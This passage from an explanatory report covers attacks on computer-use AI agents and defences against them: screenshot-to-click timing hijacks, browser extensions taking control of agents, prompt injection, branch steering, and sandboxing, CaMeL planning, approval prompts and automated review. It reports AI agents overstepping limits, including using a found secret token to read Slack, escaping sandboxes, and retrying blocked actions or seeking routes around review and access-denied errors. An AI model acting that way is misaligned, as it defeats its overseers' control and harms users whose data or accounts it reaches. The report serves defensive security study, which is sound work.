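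*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reported that agentic browsers still frequently violated the same-origin policy, even without an attack. The results describe early 2026 versions, so individual products may have changed. Whether moving data between sites is harmful depends on what the user wanted. A clerk who asks an agent to copy an invoice number from an email into the accounting program wants the number to cross between sites, but not the rest of the email.

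### The gap between looking and clicking

An agent that resists every injection can still press the wrong button, because the screen may change between the screenshot and the click. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something, such as who may open a file, and acts on the result after the situation has changed.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten *OSWorld* tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Most people would notice a new window within that time and stop, but the agent receives no new image until it has acted.

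Xu then tested whether an attacker could use the gap to capture the agent's clicks. The attacker needed to run code in the same desktop session, though without administrator rights, for example through a malicious program or a compromised software component. Each percentage below is the share of 45 trials in which the attacker captured the click.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
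|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the intended button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| The web page changes without looking different | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had positioned the hidden window where Claude usually clicked, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, so Qwen's zero doesn't mean that it noticed the window. An attacker who knew which model was in use could move the window to where that model usually clicks. Smaller notifications and dialog boxes captured no clicks from Claude, although a dialog in the middle of the screen often stopped it from finishing the task.

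Xu's remedy takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click if the area around the target has changed, if more than 0.2 per cent of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a suspicious new window has appeared. This stopped the agent in all 180 trials that used extra windows, and each check took less than 0.1 seconds. But it stopped almost none of the attacks that changed a web page invisibly, because the two screenshots matched. Preventing those would require checking the page's code as well as its appearance.

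The check caused no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/30)) at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean about three false alarms in a task with 300 clicks. Xu also set the threshold on a quiet desktop. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2 per cent is about 64 by 64 pixels, and an animated advertisement could easily exceed that.

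The main reason for caution about these results is that the attacker starts with a program already running in the user's session. Such a program can often read the user's files, record typing or generate its own clicks, so the attacker would usually have easier options than redirecting the agent. Redirecting the agent might still help the program hide, because the activity log would show the agent pressing a button during a legitimate task.

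The gap also matters when the screen changes for innocent reasons. If a supplier list reloads every ten minutes, a reload will fall within a 6.51-second gap about once in every 92 clicks (600/6.51). Most reloads won't move the button, but one that shifts the list by a row could send the click to Harlow Timber Supplies, a risk specific to graphical control. If the final check cut the gap to 0.1 seconds, a reload would fall within it about once in 6,000 clicks.

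### Control through other software

A browser extension is a small program that changes how a browser works, for example by blocking advertisements. It has more access than a web page but is not supposed to control the rest of the computer. In 2026, the security company Forever Security reported two groups of flaws that let extensions exceed those limits by taking control of AI agents.

The company calls the first group BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each affected product accepted commands from a trusted web page. An extension could take over that page and pose as the product's maker. It could then direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's Chrome extension. In Chrome, it instead gained access to local files, the camera and the microphone.

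Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw received 4.2. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account, but all five makers paid rewards, ranging from $600 to $7,000. Nobody has reported a real attack. In May, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’ AI* had described a similar problem in one of these products.

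The second case concerned Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from a logged-in session on Claude's website. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension with control of that website could send commands as the user. Claude asked for approval, but the request appeared on the page the extension controlled. In Weizman's view, the underlying mistake was to treat a logged-in web session as proof that the user had authorised a command on the computer.

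According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report because its own staff had already found the problem. In October, it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November, Dispatch was closed to new users but still available to some existing ones, and the researchers said the flaw remained exploitable. They believe two other Claude features have the same weakness but have not published a test of either.

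Forever Security sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. An attacker has to get an extension onto the victim's browser or compromise one already there. Such an extension can often read sensitive pages and act in logged-in accounts without any agent. The agent mainly adds access beyond the browser, such as to files and system commands.

That extra access didn't require graphical control. In the Dispatch test, the agent ran a command instead of clicking through a desktop program. Any agent that accepts remote instructions could have the same flaw if it can't tell whether an instruction came from the user or from other software in the user's session.

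### New flaws or old ones

In July 2025, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft sorted the weaknesses of screen agents into seven classes in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. They tested mainly OpenAI's Operator and found similar behaviour in several other systems. Each class closely resembles a weakness in older software or a way attackers deceive people, although the researchers describe all seven as unique to this kind of agent.

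| Microsoft's class | Example | Older counterpart | Role of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface deception | A button changes after the screenshot | Clickjacking, which tricks a person into pressing a disguised control | Essential |
| Remote code execution | A series of harmless-looking actions runs an attacker's program | Persuading a person to install malware | Optional, because a shell also works |
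| Exposed reasoning | A log reveals what the agent plans to do | Secrets left in error logs | Small |
| Bypassed approval | An extension answers a request meant for the user | Malware that dismisses a warning | Small |
| Indirect prompt injection | A page tells the agent to copy another site's content | Database injection | Not essential, but may increase the risk |
| Unclear identity and excessive delegation | A website can't tell the agent's click from the user's | The confused deputy | Large when the agent uses logged-in sessions |
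| Harmful content and inference | The agent enters private data in the wrong form | A faulty autofill | Small |

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, also emphasises the links between new flaws and older ones. It divides an agentic browser into four zones: the agent's conversation, the AI provider's servers, the individual websites, and the wider internet. Problems arise when data moves between these zones without adequate controls. Browser makers spent decades building such controls for websites, but an agent can bypass them when it moves data.

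Computer-use agents can make an old attack a problem again by getting around the usual defence. In cross-site request forgery, one website makes a visitor's browser submit a request to another. Many sites prevent this by putting a secret code in their forms that other websites can't read. But an agent hijacked by a hostile page can open the real form, fill it in and press Submit. The browser then sends the correct code, so the request passes the site's check.

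The usual fix for timing flaws is to lock a resource, such as a file, while a program checks and uses it. This also works badly here, because an operating system can't freeze the whole desktop for six seconds before every click. Other defences still work. For example, a bank can block other sites from displaying its pages inside theirs, to prevent them from placing an invisible copy of the bank's button under a person's or an agent's pointer.

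Exposed reasoning is probably the least familiar of the seven. An ordinary log mostly records what a program has done, but a model's written reasoning can reveal its planned next steps and its guesses about the user. Jones and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see or predict the plan could prepare a misleading screen before the agent reaches it. This could also happen to an agent without a screen, but the misleading information would have to take another form.

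Microsoft's classes mostly describe old flaws with wider reach. Graphical control matters most for flaws that depend on how the screen looks or on the user's open sessions. The others come mainly from giving a model authority to act while letting untrusted content influence it.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse its authority while doing exactly what its user asked, even without the hostile outsider that Microsoft's researchers assumed. A clerk might ask it to send Harlow Timber this year's payment spreadsheet, forgetting that a second sheet contains other suppliers' bank details. If the agent attaches the file and presses Send, it leaks confidential data.

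Ding and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks that all begin with harmless-sounding instructions. In 159, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing site or a deceptive pop-up. The other 141 are closer to the spreadsheet example, because carrying out the task causes the harm. One such task is sending an outsider a document that contains passwords. But others involve malware and forgery, so someone in the scenario may still have bad intentions.

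Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4 per cent of those 141 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 40.4 per cent. The open models averaged more than 90 per cent and never explicitly refused. These rates again count a task if any of its three runs caused harm. The researchers designed every task to contain a danger, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary office work goes wrong. The Claude models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

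Both Claude models did worse when the danger was on the screen, with rates of 82.4 per cent for Sonnet and 54.7 per cent for Opus. Ding and colleagues found this surprising because people would easily notice many of the warning signs. Agents may miss these signs because they are focused on finding the next button to press.

The agents caused harm much less often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the harmful purpose. The agents' safety training also tended to take effect in the first few steps and rarely afterwards. This is a problem in long computer tasks, where the worrying detail may be in a file that the agent opens at step 12.

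Dividing the work between models led to more harm. In one system, GPT-5 split each task into smaller jobs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out on the screen. The share of the 141 tasks that ended in harm rose from 62.4 to 92.2 per cent. Each small job could look harmless by itself. A model told only to attach a file and press Send may have no information about the file's contents or recipient.

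Some of these mistakes would happen even if the agent didn't use a screen. For example, an agent using the mail program's API could send the same spreadsheet to the same supplier. Ding and colleagues tested only agents that click, so their results can't separate the effect of clicking from that of poor judgement. Poor judgement is the more likely reason the agent sent the confidential spreadsheet, because it had to notice what the file contained before deciding whether to send it.

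## Designs that limit what an agent can do

Training and filters make a model harder to fool, but some attacks still succeed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers had an 8.5 per cent chance of hijacking Astra within 15 attempts at a scenario on Gray Swan's benchmark, even with its safeguards on. Other designs limit the damage when the model obeys a stranger or misreads the screen. If the clerk's agent can't reach the payroll site, a thief's email can't make it change salaries, even if the email fools it.

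A limit on what an agent can do is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it. A hijacked model may fail to follow an instruction to stay away from a payroll site, but a firewall can block the site whatever the model outputs.

### Separate machines

*Sandboxing* means running a program where it can see and use only what someone has explicitly allowed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no credentials by default. The usual sandbox for a click-and-type agent is its own virtual machine. As long as the barrier holds, the agent can't read or damage files on the user's computer. The company can discard the machine if something goes wrong, but that won't reverse an email or payment the agent has already sent.

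A separate machine also doesn't protect accounts that the user connects to it. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents released in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser, but they use connected tools and follow up by email and Slack. A hijacked dot couldn't search its user's laptop, but it might still forward the user's email.

A sandbox works only if it covers every route to the outside. IronClaw, an agent system described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, runs tools in a restricted environment when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through a Model Context Protocol server.

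Capable models may also break through the barrier. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench appears to test this ability, since its 22 targets include program runtimes and the proxies that control outgoing network traffic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one.

### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. The clerk's company could give the agent its own browser profile, with no login for email or payroll, and its own account in the accounting program, with no right to edit bank details. A hostile page then has no payroll session to exploit, so it matters less that agents can carry data between websites. The agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by changing every supplier's address. The company also has to pay for another user licence, and the agent can't complete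 tasks that need the clerk's email.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. The agent receives a login that expires when the task ends or after, say, 30 minutes. Once the login expires, an attacker who has stolen it or hijacked the agent can't use it, but the time limit does not prevent misuse before then. Long tasks may stop halfway until someone renews the login.

An OpenAI test suggests why expiry could be useful. Dots did a series of related tasks in which what they were authorised to do often changed without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. A separate login for each task would prevent some of these violations without relying on the model to track its own permissions.

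Credentials also need to be out of the agent's reach. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret token in the settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody in the conversation had explicitly allowed this.

### Why permissions are hard to write for clicks

The accounting program's API has a specific operation for changing bank details, which a rule can block, but a rule about clicks has no such operation to refer to. Blocking one button would still leave other routes open, such as a keyboard shortcut or a spreadsheet import. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap, because people write the policy at one level of abstraction and software has to enforce it at another.

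*ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for browser agents, shows how easily a rule limiting an agent's actions can fail. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers restricted the tool that an agent used to open web addresses, but the agent reached the same page by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

The check works better on web requests, because almost any way of opening a web page sends a request to its server. A filter on these requests can block the payroll site whichever buttons the agent clicks. The *ceLLMate* sandbox works at the request level. A filter that recognised the accounting site's requests could even block changes to bank details. But Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that desktop programs have no equivalent layer to intercept.

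Someone also has to write the rules. A phone developer can declare which permissions an app needs, but nobody knows in advance everything a general agent will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) suggests inferring the policy from the user's request or having a company's administrators write it. In the supplier example, though, if the clerk asks the agent to update Harlow Timber's record to match an email, an inferred policy would probably allow the change the thief wants.

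Named operations aren't always safer than clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that API calls and shell commands usually carry more direct authority. One badly scoped call could change every supplier's account number at once.

### CaMeL: planning before looking

CaMeL is a stricter design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 for agents that call named tools. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted content. A separate model then reads the emails or web pages and returns values for the program to use, such as a date. The planner never sees those values, so a hostile email can supply a false date but can't add a step to the program.

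This seems incompatible with click-and-type agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to them by exploiting how predictable most screens are. The planner can't know whether a browser is already open or a cookie notice covers the page, but it can write steps for each possibility. In the supplier example, the system would work like this:

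1. The planner receives the clerk's request and a list of available functions. It writes a program with branches for the situations it expects.
2. The program runs and asks the screen-reading model to describe what is on the screen.
3. A model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as whether Harlow Timber's record is open. The answer selects one of the branches that the planner has already written.
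4. When a branch calls for a click, the screen-reading model finds the control, such as the Edit button, and returns its coordinates.
5. The program clicks and checks whether the screen has changed. If not, it can try a fallback from the plan. If it runs out of steps, the task fails.

The design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only the planner determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. If the plan has no step for sending an email, no text on the screen can add one. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the screen-reading model.

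However, the guarantee doesn't cover the information that the screen-reading model returns. The original CaMeL can also track where each value came from and check whether a tool may use it. For instance, it could stop an agent from emailing a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's message. Foerster and colleagues left these checks out because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

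### How much work the agent still completes

Planning without seeing the screen makes the programs much longer. CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and about four branches on an earlier benchmark with named tools, compared with 213 lines and about 40 branches for computer use. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-use programs were fallbacks that didn't run.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance on *OSWorld*, but that figure depends on repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally with a limit of 15 steps, completed 109 tasks on its first try. The secured version completed 62 of them with five tries at each, but only 31, or 28.4 per cent, with a single try.

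The single-try figure is more relevant to an office. The benchmark uses a script to identify the successful attempt, but in a live accounting program nobody may know which attempt worked, and a failed one may already have changed a record.

Foerster and colleagues also report a 19 per cent improvement for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, but they compare three tries with the secured design to one try without it. On a single try at the 339 tasks that a script could grade, the model completed 60 normally and 51 with the secured design, in which a much larger model planned for it.

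Better planners could reduce the loss. Changing the planner made a large difference, whereas success rates over five tries stayed between 65 and 68 per cent when the researchers tried three screen-reading models on the same 60 tasks. The best planner they tested was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. The secured design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, a modest overhead if the design works.

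Some tasks remain impossible even for a good planner, because the steps appear only in untrusted content. If the clerk tells the agent to do whatever Harlow Timber's email asks, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email, and reading it would break the guarantee.

### False information on an approved route

An attacker who can't add steps to an agent's plan can still try to influence which steps run and where the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The approved plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent followed the plan, clicked the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled.

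The researchers tried two ways of checking the screen-reading model. In one, a separate model compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure. This worked for simple image advertisements, which carry a label in the structure, but not for interactive ones, whose contents the advertiser controls. In the other, a model from a different company examined the screenshot and the proposed click. It had trouble telling false cookie notices from real ones without also blocking harmless tasks.

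A specially altered image defeated both checks by making the screen-reading model choose the wrong link on a medical website and give a plausible reason for the choice. The attacker in this test had full access to the screen-reading model and could roughly predict the plan, conditions that would be harder to meet against a closed commercial product.

Branch steering is still much weaker than ordinary prompt injection. The attacker can use only the kinds of action in the plan, and misdirecting something as specific as a bank transfer would usually require deceiving the agent several times in a row. But a planned step such as clicking the button that closes a notice can do a lot of harm if the attacker chooses which button the agent clicks.

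### Asking a person

A system can stop and ask the user before acting, instead of having the action restricted in advance. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* already listed this protection. The policy for GPT-6 Astra requires approval before actions such as sending certain messages and making certain purchases.

OpenAI tested this policy in realistic workplace programs, including email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agents caused several kinds of harm.

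| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped most with transactions, perhaps because a purchase is easy to recognise. It did not reduce how often Astra leaked data. An agent that fails to identify a spreadsheet as confidential is unlikely to ask before sharing it.

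This policy also isn't a hard limit, because the model decides when to pause for approval based on its instructions, and a hijacked model might not pause. The harness could enforce the pause instead, but it would have to either recognise consequential actions from a click and a screenshot or pause before every action.

Asking a person to approve every action would waste much of the time the agent saves. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. At five seconds per approval, a person would spend 26.5 minutes approving them, for tasks that take about 96 minutes by hand.

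Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and makes one harmful request every 50 working days. The user would see about 2,000 requests for each harmful one, and could easily approve the harmful one out of habit. Fewer requests would help, but the software would then have to choose which actions need approval.

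Users can also turn the requests off. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude for Chrome read a user's email and documents. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity by default but critical for users who had selected "Act without asking".

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action if the agent writes the approval request based on a misunderstanding. A clerk who sees "Update Harlow Timber's bank details?" may not realize that the agent has opened the record for a different supplier, Harlow Timber Supplies. It would be safer for the accounting program to take the supplier's number, name and new account from the record about to change and send them to the clerk's phone. This also keeps the request away from web pages or extensions that might answer it.

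### Asking another model

Automated review avoids the problem of human fatigue. OpenAI's Auto-review, built into its Codex agent, uses a second model to check certain actions that go beyond a predefined sandbox. It blocks any action the model classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

OpenAI measured the effect with its internal computer-use safety benchmark, which records the share of tasks in which the agent causes an unintended harmful outcome. OpenAI deliberately selected tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often the agent causes such outcomes in ordinary work.

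| Model | Failures without Auto-review | Failures with Auto-review | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 25% |

Changing the model reduced failures more than adding Auto-review did. Astra without Auto-review failed less often than Sol with it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5 per cent of the time and its Claude Opus 5 failed 11.5 per cent, both without Auto-review. The comparison between companies is less reliable than the one between OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose the tasks and ran the tests, and the companies' tools and safeguards differed.

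The reviewer missed a much larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's. It missed about 20 per cent of Sol's, since the failure rate was 22.0 per cent before review and 4.3 per cent after. If it had missed the same share of Astra's, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 0.5 per cent instead of 1.8. Chance may explain part of the difference, since Astra's failures were rare. Another likely reason is that a better agent avoids the obvious mistakes, and the ones it still makes also look reasonable to a reviewer.

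OpenAI's own tests partly support this explanation. The reviewer was somewhat worse at catching harmful actions when it was unclear whether the user had authorised them. These are also the cases an agent is most likely to misjudge. Using a reviewer from another company may reduce shared errors, but the altered image in Foerster and colleagues' experiment got past such a reviewer. A reviewer that reads the same false email as the agent may also be misled by it.

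A reviewer can also block legitimate work. OpenAI replayed 5,000 real requests from its employees' dots to measure how often the reviewer would refuse them. However, its benchmark scores count only harmful outcomes, so a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Blocking an action works only if the agent accepts the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review in 5 per cent of test runs, mostly by trying something similar again, while Astra never did. But when the restriction came from its surroundings, such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for another way to finish the job in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, and the stakes were mostly low. Still, a company that blocks a change through the API should expect that an agent may try to make it on screen instead.

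### The designs applied to Harlow Timber

Suppose again that the clerk asks an agent to update Harlow Timber's record from an email that a thief may have sent. The table shows how each design would handle four possible failures.

| Failure | Restricted account and sites | Plan written in advance | Automatic review | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email tells the agent to change salaries | Stops it | Stops it, because the plan has no such step | Probably stops it | Stops it if the clerk reads the request |
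| The email contains the thief's account number | Stops it only if the agent can't edit bank details | Doesn't stop it | May miss it, because the clerk asked for the update | Stops it only if someone checks the number elsewhere |
| The list moves and the agent opens Harlow Timber Supplies | Doesn't stop it | May stop it, if the plan checks the supplier's number | May stop it | Stops it if the request shows the record that is really open |
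| A false notice leads to a forged login page | Stops it if the site isn't on the approved list | Doesn't stop the click | May miss it | Rarely helps, because closing a notice seldom needs approval |

The thief's account number is the hardest case, because the agent makes the kind of change the clerk requested. Someone needs to phone the supplier on a number the company already had to confirm the change, which is also sensible when a human clerk makes it. Alternatively, the agent can prepare the update and leave a person to enter the bank details, but then the company has automated less of the job.

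### What the limits remove

Companies use screen agents largely because they can work in many programs that nobody has prepared for them. Most of these limits require preparation. If creating and testing the restrictions for one program costs L, the earlier break-even rule becomes

N < (F − L) / (g − a)

where F is the cost of an API connection, and g and a are the costs per task through the screen and the API. With the earlier figures and an invented L of $5,000, the break-even point falls from 1,316 tasks to about 987. An API connection also needs restrictions, but its vendor has already done part of the work by naming the operations.

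The loss of flexibility may matter more than the cost. An agent with one restricted account, a short list of sites and a plan written in advance resembles a recorded script. It can still find a button that has moved, but it can't follow an unexpected link to another company's portal or work out a procedure the plan doesn't cover.

A company can avoid some of this loss by splitting the work between two agents. One could read widely in a disposable browser with no logins, while the other could change records but never see text from strangers. That would work well for researching a new supplier, but less well for updating Harlow Timber's bank details, because the new account number still has to pass from the stranger's email into the payment record.
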